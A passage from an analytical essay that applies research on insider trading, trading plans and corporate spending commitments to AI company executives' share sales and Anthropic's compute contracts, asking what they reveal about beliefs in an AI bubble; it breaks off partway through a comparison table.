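The two studies differ on large companies, and the leading AI companies are among the largest in the world. Lakonishok and Lee found that insiders had an edge mainly at small companies. At the largest ones, the stocks managers were selling did slightly better over the next year than those they were buying. They thought it much less likely that insiders at a big technology company such as Microsoft would know more than other investors. Jeng and colleagues found no significant difference between purchases at small and large companies. One reason may be that Lakonishok and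 Lee counted companies equally, while Jeng and colleagues gave more weight to bigger trades.

The simplest explanation for the difference is diversification. Executives with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell shares whatever they expect the price to do, but they usually buy more only if they think the shares are cheap. In the trades that Jeng and colleagues studied, sales outnumbered purchases by about five to three, and the average sale was worth $123,100, compared with $30,700 for the average purchase.

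Informed sales are hard to detect in an average because most sales are ordinary. Suppose one sale in twenty comes just before a 10% fall, and the price doesn't change on average after the rest. The average return after a sale is then −0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero in noisy data, even though a few sellers avoided a 10% loss.

The law probably widens the gap. Shareholders who bought at the higher price may sue an executive who sells just before bad news. An executive who expects good news can put off a sale without having to file a Form 4.

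Insiders also tend to sell after their shares have risen. The stocks that Jeng and colleagues studied had beaten the market by about 12% over the 100 days before an insider sale, and their returns afterward were not unusual. Mark Stevens's record at Nvidia fits this common pattern, since his biggest sales were at prices above $210.

These results make director Chris Liddell's purchase of $5 million of stock one of the more interesting Anthropic trades of November 2026. It is a little less informative than it looks, because Jeng and colleagues counted only open-market purchases. Liddell bought at the IPO, where a director's purchase also helps to advertise the offering.

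### Sorting routine sales from the rest

A better way to find the informed sales is to look at the seller's habits. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) used US insiders' open-market trades from 1986 to 2007. At the start of each year, it took every insider who had traded in each of the previous three years. It classified those who had traded in the same calendar month in all three years as routine traders and the rest as opportunistic, then tracked what happened after each group's later trades.

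The paper illustrates the rule with two directors of one company, whose names are changed. One had traded every April for years and sold again in April 1997, and the stock rose 3.2% over the next month. The other had no regular pattern of trading and sold that December. The company then admitted it was still losing customers, a state government opened an investigation, and the stock fell 12.6% in a month.

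The same contrast appeared across the whole sample. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the stock's return in the following month differed from the return after insider trades in general.

| Trade | Routine traders | Opportunistic traders |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | +0.14 | +0.90 |
| Sale | +0.04 | −0.78 |

A portfolio that bought what opportunistic insiders bought and bet against what they sold, giving larger companies more weight, earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month, or 9.8% a year. The same strategy with routine traders lost 0.20% a month, a result indistinguishable from zero. Opportunistic trades also predicted later news about the company, including earnings announcements and analysts' forecasts, while routine trades did not.

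These results suggest that about half of all insider sales carry information, contrary to the older studies. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 0.82% figure only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. In the portfolio tests, much of the gap between the two kinds of sale seems to come from stocks doing oddly well after routine sales, which is hard to explain, rather than from stocks doing badly after opportunistic ones. The rule could also classify only about a third of insider trades, because most insiders don't trade every year.

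The label "opportunistic" does not imply wrongdoing, since nearly half of the classified trades received it and most of those traders had simply sold at irregular times. However, opportunistic traders were more likely to face SEC enforcement later, and the group included Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Stevens's record from December 2025 to September 2026 is too short to classify him, because the rule requires his trades from 2023, 2024 and 2025. If he had sold every June in those years, all his 2026 sales would count as routine, including the $946 million he sold around September. Cohen and colleagues got similar results with a stricter version, in which only trades in the habitual month are routine. That version would be fairer here, because his September sales would count as opportunistic unless he usually sold in September too.

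Anthropic's founders have no trading record. Even if their IPO sale counted as a first trade, the rule could not classify them before January 2029.

### Sales under trading plans

In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Jagolinzer found that insiders' sales under 10b5-1 plans tended to follow good company performance and come before bad performance, even though planned sales ought to be uninformative because an executive who signs a plan gives up the choice of date. These insiders also did better on their sales than colleagues who sold without plans. Jagolinzer had to rely on plans that someone had chosen to disclose, which may not be typical.

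*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample and included the date each plan was adopted. Executives who sold restricted stock had to report that date to the SEC on Form 144, but 99% of them filed on paper, so the researchers bought scanned copies from a commercial vendor. The copies covered 20,595 plans, 10,123 executives and $105.3 billion in sales between January 2016 and May 2020.

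One study measured how each stock did against its industry in the six months after the first sale under an insider's prearranged trading plan. On average, the stock trailed its industry by 2.5% if that sale came within 30 days of signing the plan, and by 1.5% if it came after 30 to 60 days. There was no such effect after longer waits.

Plans for a single sale, about half of the total, were more suspicious. The stock trailed its industry after these sales however long the executive had waited to sell, by as much as 4% when the wait was short. The stock also trailed by 2% to 3% when an executive signed a plan and sold before the company's next quarterly results, which executives normally have a good idea of before the public does.

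Larcker and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't show that any particular sale was improper, and their data left out sales of ordinary, unrestricted shares. But the effect disappeared when sellers had waited long enough that their private information should have been stale, as one would expect if some executives were selling on such information.

Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) compared chief executives' stock sales under trading plans with their other stock sales and found opportunism in both, though less in the planned sales. Planned sales were more opportunistic when they made up a larger fraction of the chief executive's wealth in the company. Chief executives also seemed to benefit from cancelling some plans and setting minimum sale prices.

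The 2022 reform made directors and officers wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before selling under it, which barred sales in the period where Larcker and colleagues had found the worst results. In *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) examined 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among planned sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of signing fell from 31.1% before the reform to 1.7% after it.

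Planned sales also became worse predictors of a falling price after the reform. The abnormal return in the 180 days after a planned sale was 6.3 percentage points higher than before, and insiders became 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell under a plan ahead of disappointing earnings. The fraction of all insider sales made under plans fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%, so insiders did not abandon plans in large numbers because of the stricter rules.

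This comparison is awkward because stock prices fell steeply for most of 2022, before the reform took effect, and mostly rose afterward. Kim and colleagues therefore compared planned and unplanned sales made in the same quarter, and planned sales still improved more.

It is harder to say why. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, point out that companies were already tightening their trading policies. Regulators had been hinting at new rules since 2020, and in 2021 the SEC sued Matthew Panuwat, a biotechnology executive who had learned that his employer was about to be acquired and then bought shares in a rival. The case rested partly on his employer's trading policy, and law firms told their clients to review theirs.

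If the companies' own controls caused much of the improvement, a plan deserves less trust at a company with weak controls. The results of Kim and colleagues partly fit this, because the improvement was concentrated at companies where insiders had often sold soon after signing a plan. Those companies had the most bad practice to remove, whether the law or a stricter general counsel removed it.

Unplanned sales changed much less after the reform. Stocks still dropped relative to the market right after these sales, as they had before, and insiders who had once sold quickly under plans seemed to keep selling opportunistically outside their plans. Kim and colleagues searched company reports through mid-2025 for insiders who had ended a sales plan early, and found that the stock tended to rise after the cancellation.

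Tim Teter's planned sale of Nvidia stock in November has none of the warning signs in these studies, because it was small, came long after he signed the plan and wasn't the plan's only sale. Stevens sold without a plan, and such sales still predict bad news on average. Neither fact outweighs the specific evidence about each man, but together they suggest the press was right to pay more attention to Stevens.

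### Talk and trades that point in opposite directions

Other researchers have compared insiders' trades with what the insiders said. Paul Brockman, Xu Li and S. McKay Price used software to measure how upbeat executives' words were in 2,880 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors, from 2004 to 2007. They then looked at how each company's most senior people traded its shares over the next 90 days. *Executives’ Misleading Signals to Investors on Conference Calls*, in strategy+business, summarizes their working paper.

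The executives tended to sell more after upbeat calls and buy more after gloomy ones. Even a small increase in upbeat language was associated with nearly two more sales than purchases over the 90 days. The gap between tone and trades was widest among chief executives. The pattern was stronger at small companies, where fewer analysts check what executives say. Most of the tone came from the question-and-answer session rather than the prepared remarks.

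Brockman and his colleagues thought this looked deliberate, though they conceded that intentions are hard to establish. The trades could also be innocent. An upbeat call after a good quarter may push up the share price, which gives an executive with too much of their wealth in the company a good reason to sell some shares. An executive who is honestly gloomy about the last quarter may still buy shares because they think investors have overreacted. The study controlled for some influences on trading, but a sincere optimist who sells to diversify would have much the same trading record as an executive who was misleading investors.

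Research on the timing of news makes innocent explanations for some insider trades harder to accept. Cheng and Lo (2006) studied the forecasts that companies choose to publish in *Insider Trading and Voluntary Disclosures*. Companies issued more forecasts of bad news, which lowers the share price, before their managers bought shares. The managers also bought more after the bad news than before it. The link was stronger when the chief executive was the buyer.

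Cheng and Lo found no matching increase in good news when managers sold, and they attributed this to the greater risk of a lawsuit. That fits with the earnings calls, because an executive who issues an optimistic forecast and then sells can be sued if it proves wrong, but nobody can prove that a cheerful tone was false.

Insiders also sell around investor conferences, where companies present themselves to fund managers. *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study that found insider selling rose markedly just before these presentations, and was higher when the company had been releasing news ahead of the event. Someone who merely needed cash, or who feared a lawsuit, would do better to wait until after the presentation, when the public had heard the new information.

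Investors already seem to discount some of what managers say. *Differences in Conference Call Tones* (Brockman, Li and Price, 2015) found that managers sounded much more optimistic than analysts, and that investors reacted more strongly to the analysts' tone. A study summarized by the CFA Institute found that shifts in managers' tone on earnings calls predicted later returns, and that negative shifts were more informative than positive ones. Cheap-talk theory predicts that statements against the speaker's interest will be more informative.

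But an executive who is about to buy benefits from pessimism. When an AI leader calls the market a bubble, these studies are a reason to check whether the speaker or the speaker's company bought anything at the lower prices that followed. If the speaker sold, the trade matches the claim, which was the less common pattern in the earnings-call study.

### Insiders who hold on and turn out to be wrong

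In the studies described so far, insiders knew as much as the market or more. But insiders can also be wrong, so observers who take a founder's large retained stake as a sign that the company is worth its price may be mistaken.

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) studied the chief executives of 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. Executives usually can't sell their company stock options, so when the options have risen a lot in value, it is usually best to exercise them well before they expire and spread the money over other investments. Some chief executives persistently kept their options instead. If they had waited because they knew good news was coming, they should have profited from it, but on average they did no better than if they had exercised earlier and bought an S&P 500 index fund.

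Malmendier and Tate concluded that these executives were overconfident. Their companies' investment also rose and fell more closely with available cash, as one would expect from a chief executive who overrates the company's projects and thinks outside investors undervalue its shares. A founder's retained stake and the company's heavy spending are therefore not always separate evidence of good prospects, because the same overconfidence can produce both.

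The internet boom of the late 1990s offers a closer parallel to AI. Schultz and Zaman (2001), in *Do the Individuals Closest to Internet Firms Believe They Are Overvalued?*, studied internet companies that went public near the peak. If the founders and managers had thought the prices were far too high, they should have sold as much stock as buyers would take. But the internet companies tended to sell a smaller share of their equity than other newly listed companies, and their insiders sold less of their own stock. The companies also bought other businesses rapidly. On balance, Schultz and Zaman thought this looked more like a race for market share than an attempt to profit from overpriced stock.

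Most of these companies traded on the Nasdaq, whose index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Most insiders who kept their stock had not foreseen the fall any better than the public.

This history doesn't show that all the insiders were sincere. A company that thinks its shares are overpriced can profit by using them to buy other businesses, so the acquisitions are consistent with either sincerity or insincerity. Heavy selling at the IPO would also have alarmed buyers and lowered the price, and lock-ups stopped insiders from selling for months afterward. But an investor who took the insiders' small sales as a sign that prices were reasonable would have lost a lot of money. Anthropic's founders sold 1.4% of their shares at the IPO, which is a reassuring sign that they believe what they say, but a much weaker sign that they are right.

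Insiders do better as a group. Lakonishok and Lee added up managers' trades across the whole market and found that stocks did well after periods of heavy buying and poorly after periods of heavy selling, a difference of more than 10 percentage points a year. Insiders tend to buy after prices fall and sell after they rise. That strategy alone would have worked fairly well in those years, but insiders did better still. Earlier research by Nejat Seyhun found that insiders sold heavily before the crash of October 1987 and bought heavily after it. The 21 years Lakonishok and Lee studied included only a few booms and crashes, so their result depends on far fewer independent events than the million trades in their data.

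### Companies that talk about AI more than they invest in it

The studies above cover executives' personal trades, while newer research compares what companies say about AI with what they spend on it. Researchers call the gap "AI-washing", meaning a company exaggerates or invents its AI abilities.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Li that compared how much US companies discussed AI in their annual reports with their research spending and AI patents. In about 10.8% of company-quarters, the discussion and the investment diverged by more than a set threshold. Similar studies of Chinese companies found 12% to 15%. Li also found that share prices jumped briefly after companies packed their disclosures with AI terms, whether or not the claims had substance. Another study that Wen and Guo cite found that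 exaggerated claims clustered just before companies sold new shares.

Wen and Guo's own work covers 4,892 companies listed in mainland China from 2019 to mid-2025. They trained a system to compare claims in annual reports with the companies' images and videos, and with harder evidence such as patents, job advertisements and purchases of computing equipment. In an argument that applies Spence's theory of diplomas to annual reports, they say that generative AI has made an impressive report easy to write, so readers can no longer tell from the words which companies have real AI abilities, while patents and hiring remain hard to fake.

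Their system agreed well with human reviewers, but at least one of their figures looks doubtful. They first flagged company-quarters in the top 25% for AI talk and the bottom 25% for AI investment, compared with the same industry and year. They report flagging 21,847 of 88,412, or 24.7%. At most 25% could meet both conditions, so nearly every company-quarter in the top group for talk would have to be in the bottom group for investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 6% would qualify. The idea of checking claims against patents and hiring doesn't depend on this number, but the size of the problem in China is uncertain.

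These studies are of little use for judging the best-known AI leaders. Anthropic, for example, spent $17.5 billion in a single quarter, so it is clearly investing in AI as well as talking about it. The method works better for the hundreds of ordinary listed companies that have begun to mention AI in every report. But it gives the wrong result for some of them, since a retailer that rents good AI from a supplier may have no AI patents and a small research budget.

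### Applying averages to a few AI leaders

These studies describe averages over thousands of trades, which can be real but still useless for judging one person. Cohen and colleagues found that stocks did 0.78 percentage points worse in the month after an opportunistic sale. A stock with a volatility of 50% a year moves by about 14% in a typical month, so an opportunistic sale would raise its chance of doing worse than usual the next month from 50% to only about 52%. An observer would need roughly 1,400 unrelated opportunistic sales to be reasonably sure that the effect existed.

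Insider trades also seem to predict returns only in the near term. Jeng and colleagues found that the gains from insider purchases all came within six months, and that the purchases did not predict returns over the following two and a half years. The abnormal returns that Cohen and colleagues found also stopped growing after about six months. Insiders seem to trade on things like the next earnings report or the loss of a big customer. An executive's trades are therefore reasonable evidence about the company's next few quarters, but poor evidence about whether AI will pay off by 2030.

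These studies all measure the success of insider trades by the share price, so they don't test beliefs about catastrophe. Even a perfect record of well-timed sales would only show that an executive is good at predicting the company's business.

The people in these samples were also far less wealthy than AI founders, for whom even a $280 million sale changes little. Trades by executives who joined later, such as Teter, are much more like the trades in the studies.

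The market-wide result is probably the most useful one for judging talk of a bubble. If insiders across dozens of chip makers, cloud companies and data center builders were selling much more than they usually do, and hardly any were buying, that would be better evidence that people in the industry thought prices were too high than one chief executive's sale or public remark. A count of these trades would have to allow for insiders selling more after any large price rise, and it would have the same gaps as the Form 4 data.

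The best-informed sellers may be lesser-known insiders. Cohen and colleagues found that, among opportunistic traders, the trades that best predicted company news came from insiders who lived near the company and were not its chief executive, finance chief or chairman. At an AI company, the people who know most about an unreleased model or a failed training run are often researchers, who don't have to file a Form 4.

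## What spending commitments reveal about belief

Each of Anthropic's founders sold about $280 million of stock at the IPO. The company has promised to pay its suppliers, mostly providers of computing power, about that much every day and a half until September 2027. A promise that large looks like strong evidence that the company's leaders believe what they say about AI's future, but how strong depends on how much the company is actually obliged to pay and who loses if the leaders are wrong.

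Headline figures are a poor guide to what a company has committed to spend or what its leaders believe. In September 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. In late October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the total at up to $750 billion. The figures differ partly because Anthropic was signing new contracts that autumn and partly because they cover different things. The $417 billion, for example, was for leases.

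### Anthropic's $900 billion in parts

Anthropic put its capital commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

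The table sorts the spending by how firmly Anthropic has to pay. Some rows may overlap, and they don't add up to the total.

| Kind of spending | Main examples | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | Computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | Google, to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion |
| | Amazon, to April 2036 | At least $110 billion |
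| Leases | Five-year leases of Google-designed chips through Broadcom | About $161 billion |
| Cancellable at 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Conditional, or open to termination | Suppliers that still need finance, sites or permits | About $213.8 billion |
| No fixed value, outside the total | Agreements that depend on price and delivery | $150 billion to $175 billion |

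Money already spent is the strongest evidence of belief, but it is also the smallest amount. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money.

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage", according to a prospectus passage quoted in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. The fixed payments are therefore evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand to last, but its customers have not shown the same confidence.

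The SpaceX contract shows that a headline figure can be much larger than the amount a company is obliged to pay. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the three-year total. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how the terms changed. By October the price was about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, but only after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would be over by the end of May, and it would have paid at most about $19 billion from December onward, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

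The exit clause reflects SpaceX's wish to keep its options open more than any doubt on Anthropic's part. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other users for the machines. Anthropic later accepted a longer period without an exit at more than twice the monthly price, which suggests that it badly needed the capacity.

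Anthropic also buys options of its own. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data center space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). It would have less reason to wait if it were sure of demand.

The $213.8 billion depends partly on other companies. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, so this amount reflects plans as well as firm obligations.

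Anthropic's spending promises for the 2030s are weak evidence of what it believes for another reason. If AI disappointed badly, Anthropic could go bankrupt, and its suppliers would collect only part of what it owed them. A contract that runs to 2036 would cost its shareholders little extra in that case, because they can't lose more than their shares. Amazon takes a bigger risk by accepting the promise, so the later years of the contract are better evidence of what Amazon believes.

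### How confident a builder has to be

Suppose a data center costs $100 billion. It will be worth $300 billion if demand arrives and $40 billion if it doesn't. Leaving out interest and any dislike of risk, a company that pays for it all should build if

300p + 40(1 − p) ≥ 100

where p is the chance that demand arrives. The answer is p ≥ 60/260, or about 23%. An observer who sees the company build can conclude that its leaders put the chance at 23% or higher. They might think it is 30% or 95%, and they would build in either case.

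A company needs less confidence in future demand to start building if it can cancel later. Suppose it could cancel after spending $20 billion, and would know by then whether demand was coming. It would gain $200 billion if demand came and lose $20 billion if it didn't, so it should start building if it thinks the chance of demand is above about 9%. A cancellable order therefore reveals much less about the company's belief than a firm order of the same size.

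Borrowing lowers the threshold too. Suppose the owners put in $30 billion and borrow $70 billion. They must repay $80 billion, and the lenders take whatever is left if the project fails. If demand arrives, the owners have $220 billion after repayment, and if it doesn't, they have nothing. They therefore break even if the probability of demand arriving is 30/220, or about 14%.

The lenders need to be much more confident than the owners. They get $80 billion if the project succeeds and $40 billion if it fails, so they recover their $70 billion on average only if the chance of success is at least 75%. Lenders who thought it was 23% would demand $170 billion on success, which would raise the owners' threshold back to 23%. Cheap debt on a risky project therefore means that either the lenders are optimistic or someone richer has promised to repay them.

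### OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI's commitments are harder to break down. In November 2025, Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when the company expected a little over $20 billion in yearly revenue. Some of the deals behind such announcements were not binding. Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI in September 2025, but its finance chief told investors in December that the companies had not completed a definitive agreement, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Nvidia invested $30 billion in February 2026.

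That same month, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. That figure was a target, whereas Anthropic has signed contracts worth $451.6 billion through the end of 2030, with disclosed conditions. Parekh expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027. Until it publishes a registration document, outsiders can't tell how much of its total is firm and how much is conditional, so the total is weaker evidence of its leaders' expectations than Anthropic's is.

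Amazon spends mostly its own money. In February 2026 it forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, nearly three times what Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027, though Amazon's figure also covers warehouses and satellites. The forecast was not binding, and Amazon could cut the next year's budget. But a finished data center is a sunk cost, and Amazon's shareholders bear the loss if it sits empty.

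Amazon can justify spending on machines for Anthropic without believing that AI will transform the economy. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, so Amazon mainly needs to believe that Anthropic will pay or that somebody else will rent the machines. If Amazon is wrong, it could survive on its shopping and cloud businesses. The same mistake could destroy Anthropic, so a dollar of firm commitment is stronger evidence of confidence from Anthropic than from Amazon.

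### Suppliers who buy their customers' shares

Some of the money AI companies spend comes from their own suppliers. In November 2026, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock at the IPO price, in a private sale alongside the public one. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

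An investment like this can cost the supplier less than it appears to. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a customer's stock, and the customer spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. If nobody else wanted the chips, the chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion for the stock, so it breaks even if the stock turns out to be worth 30% of the price. If other buyers would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the stock has cost the full $10 billion. Supplier finance is therefore better evidence of belief during a shortage. In June 2026 SpaceX told the SEC of a shortage of the most advanced computing capacity, which suggests that the suppliers' stock purchases in November were closer to the second case.

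Nearly half of the $26 billion replaced earlier promises. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion reduced that commitment to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that. Both companies paid early and gave up conditions on the money, which is some evidence of confidence, but much weaker than $12.5 billion of new money would have been. In May, Anthropic similarly included $15 billion of previously committed money from large cloud companies in a funding round, so adding up the headline figures can count the same money twice.

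Google also had reasons to buy that had little to do with whether $83 was a good price. It already held Anthropic stock worth about $137 billion at that price. If its purchase reassured other investors enough to raise the share price by 7%, the gain on the old shares would about equal the cost of the new ones. At least $121.3 billion of revenue depends on Anthropic's staying in business, and the $10 billion purchase is about 8% of that.

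Broadcom supplies equipment that Anthropic leases, offers to lend Anthropic money for some of the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. It could lose money on all three if Anthropic failed. The leases are worth far more than the shares, so Broadcom's decision to supply the equipment is stronger evidence of its confidence in Anthropic than the stock purchase is.

### Data center debt on someone else's books

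Companies can also build data centers with debt that never appears on their own balance sheets. Typically a separate company borrows the money, builds the site and rents it to the technology company, which reports the rent instead of the loan.

In October 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build a $27 billion data center in Louisiana. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Bond investors supplied most of the money. Meta's initial lease runs for four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to make a capped payment to compensate for a fall in the site's value.

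The bond investors are relying mostly on Meta, which earns enough from advertising to pay the rent even if the data center is useless, so they need not believe anything about AI. That is why they can accept modest interest on a project that might fail. Otherwise, they would need to think it 75% likely to succeed. The guarantee reflects Meta's own belief that demand will last. Without the guarantee, Meta's option to leave after four years would make the deal weak evidence of that belief.

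Smaller suppliers can't offer lenders a guarantee as good as Meta's, so they borrow against their contracts with customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that capacity may arrive late or not at all if they can't get it. In October 2026 Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. SpaceX rents out computing power and would gain if customers worried about its smaller rivals, so his claim may be self-serving. If he was right, lenders had become doubtful, and much of the $213.8 billion might never be spent, however optimistic Anthropic's leaders were.

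US accounting rules also keep many future commitments off the balance sheet. A company generally doesn't record a lease as a debt until it can use the building or machines, and it doesn't record most promises to buy cloud services in later years. Much of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is therefore missing from its balance sheet, though the company describes it elsewhere in its filings.

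### Why Amodei doesn't buy more

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei described a "cone of uncertainty" in deciding how much computing power to buy. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to a yearly pace of $8 billion to $10 billion, and he didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. But data centers take one or two years to build, so he had to decide then how much to buy for 2027. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if he bought too little and could go bankrupt if he bought too much. He said the company wanted to buy an amount it could afford "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning one with only a 10% chance of a worse outcome.

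In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on whether this was consistent with his forecasts. Amodei said he had a 50/50 hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He also found it hard to see how the industry would not earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. Patel replied that anyone who believed this should want as much computing power as possible.

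Amodei calculated that if revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. Because contracts run for about five years, that would be a $5 trillion commitment. If revenue came in at $800 billion instead, the company would lose at least $200 billion a year and fail. He was confident about the technology but thought customers might take one to five years to start paying trillions for it. He concluded that Anthropic should buy enough computing power to support revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars.

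Patel objected that geniuses in a data center would not need to wait for customers, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei said that work such as clinical trials would still take time, and that each extra dollar for AI research brings less progress once a company is spending $50 billion a year. They disagreed mainly about how quickly very capable AI would make money, and purchases alone don't show who is right.

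Amodei's caution can make sense even for someone who thinks success is likely. A 50% chance of success is well above the 23% needed to break even in the example, but the example treats the project as a single bet. A company that buys too little can buy more the next year, while one that goes bankrupt can't try again. Waiting therefore loses less than signing $5 trillion of contracts a year too early.

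Readers can check his account against the purchases in Anthropic's later filings. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the company's commitments average about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58 cents on computing power for each dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that rate, $117 billion would support about $200 billion of revenue a year, roughly three times the third-quarter pace, which fits what he told Patel. The company may still add contracts for 2029 and 2030. Its computing costs per dollar of revenue have also fallen a great deal since early 2025, so the same spending could support more revenue.

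Third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year and well above the range Amodei had given in December. A company that had planned for a bad year should then have run short of computing power, and Anthropic did. It used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this spending and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The shortage is also consistent with an ordinary forecasting error, but not with secretly planning for the boom.

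The listing has also made the promises safer. If revenue never rose above the third-quarter pace and costs other than computing stayed at about $23 billion a year in cash, Anthropic would pay out about $260 billion more than it took in by the end of 2030. Its cash at the end of June and the $117 billion it expected to keep from the November share sales come to about $250 billion, so it could last almost until 2031 without growing or cancelling any contracts. But it signed most of these contracts before the November sales. At that time, paying for them without growth would have meant raising far more money, so signing them was better evidence of confidence, either in future sales or in investors' willingness to buy the stock.

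Anthropic's purchases of computing power don't confirm Amodei's timeline. Patel pointed out that they would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars. If people with either view would buy about the same amount, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Amodei replied that the industry was on course to match his forecast, because it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power that year and tripling the amount annually. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt each year, that would mean trillions of dollars of spending by 2028 or 2029. But most of that spending depends on the tripling continuing, which was itself a forecast. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand to grow well beyond its 2026 level, but almost no evidence that they expect a country of geniuses by 2028.

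### Spending to avoid falling behind

Companies may also spend because they fear what happens if they don't. Suppose the company in the break-even example would lose $200 billion of its existing business to rivals if demand arrived and it had not built the data center. Building then pays if

260p − 60 ≥ −200p

which gives a threshold of 13% instead of 23%. If the owners also borrow on the terms described earlier, it falls to about 7%. At that point leaders who think the project will probably fail should still build it. They could even call the industry's spending a bubble and mean it.

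Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mowshowitz says Anthropic makes a similar argument about research in its S-1, because it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. That expectation gives the company a reason to buy computing power even if its sales forecasts are modest.

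Outsiders can't easily tell why a company is spending, because one that fears falling behind signs the same contracts as one that expects large profits. The two would react differently to a binding limit on everyone's spending. A company that spends only to keep up should welcome the limit, since it would save money without losing customers, while a company that expects each data center to triple its money should resist it.

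Fear of rivals justifies only so much spending. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing power was worth much more than $300 billion, Patel said it was if a competitor was buying that much. Amodei agreed that the extra computing power would bring some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

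## Bubble warnings compared with what the speakers did

Heavy spending alone doesn't discredit a leader's warning of a bubble, since a leader can sincerely believe the warning and still spend to keep up with rivals. To judge a particular warning, an observer needs to know exactly what the leader claimed and what the leader and the company bought and sold around the same time.

Of the five speakers in the table, only Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, denied that there was a bubble. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, attacked his rivals' business model, not their share prices. The Nasdaq figures run to December 1, 2026, when the index closed at 24,800 as AI shares recovered from a November sell-off, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

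| Speaker and date | Claim | What the speaker or company did | Prices by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, August 2025 | Investors as a whole are overexcited about AI | Staff sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, and OpenAI announced about $1.4 trillion of commitments | Nasdaq up 14% |
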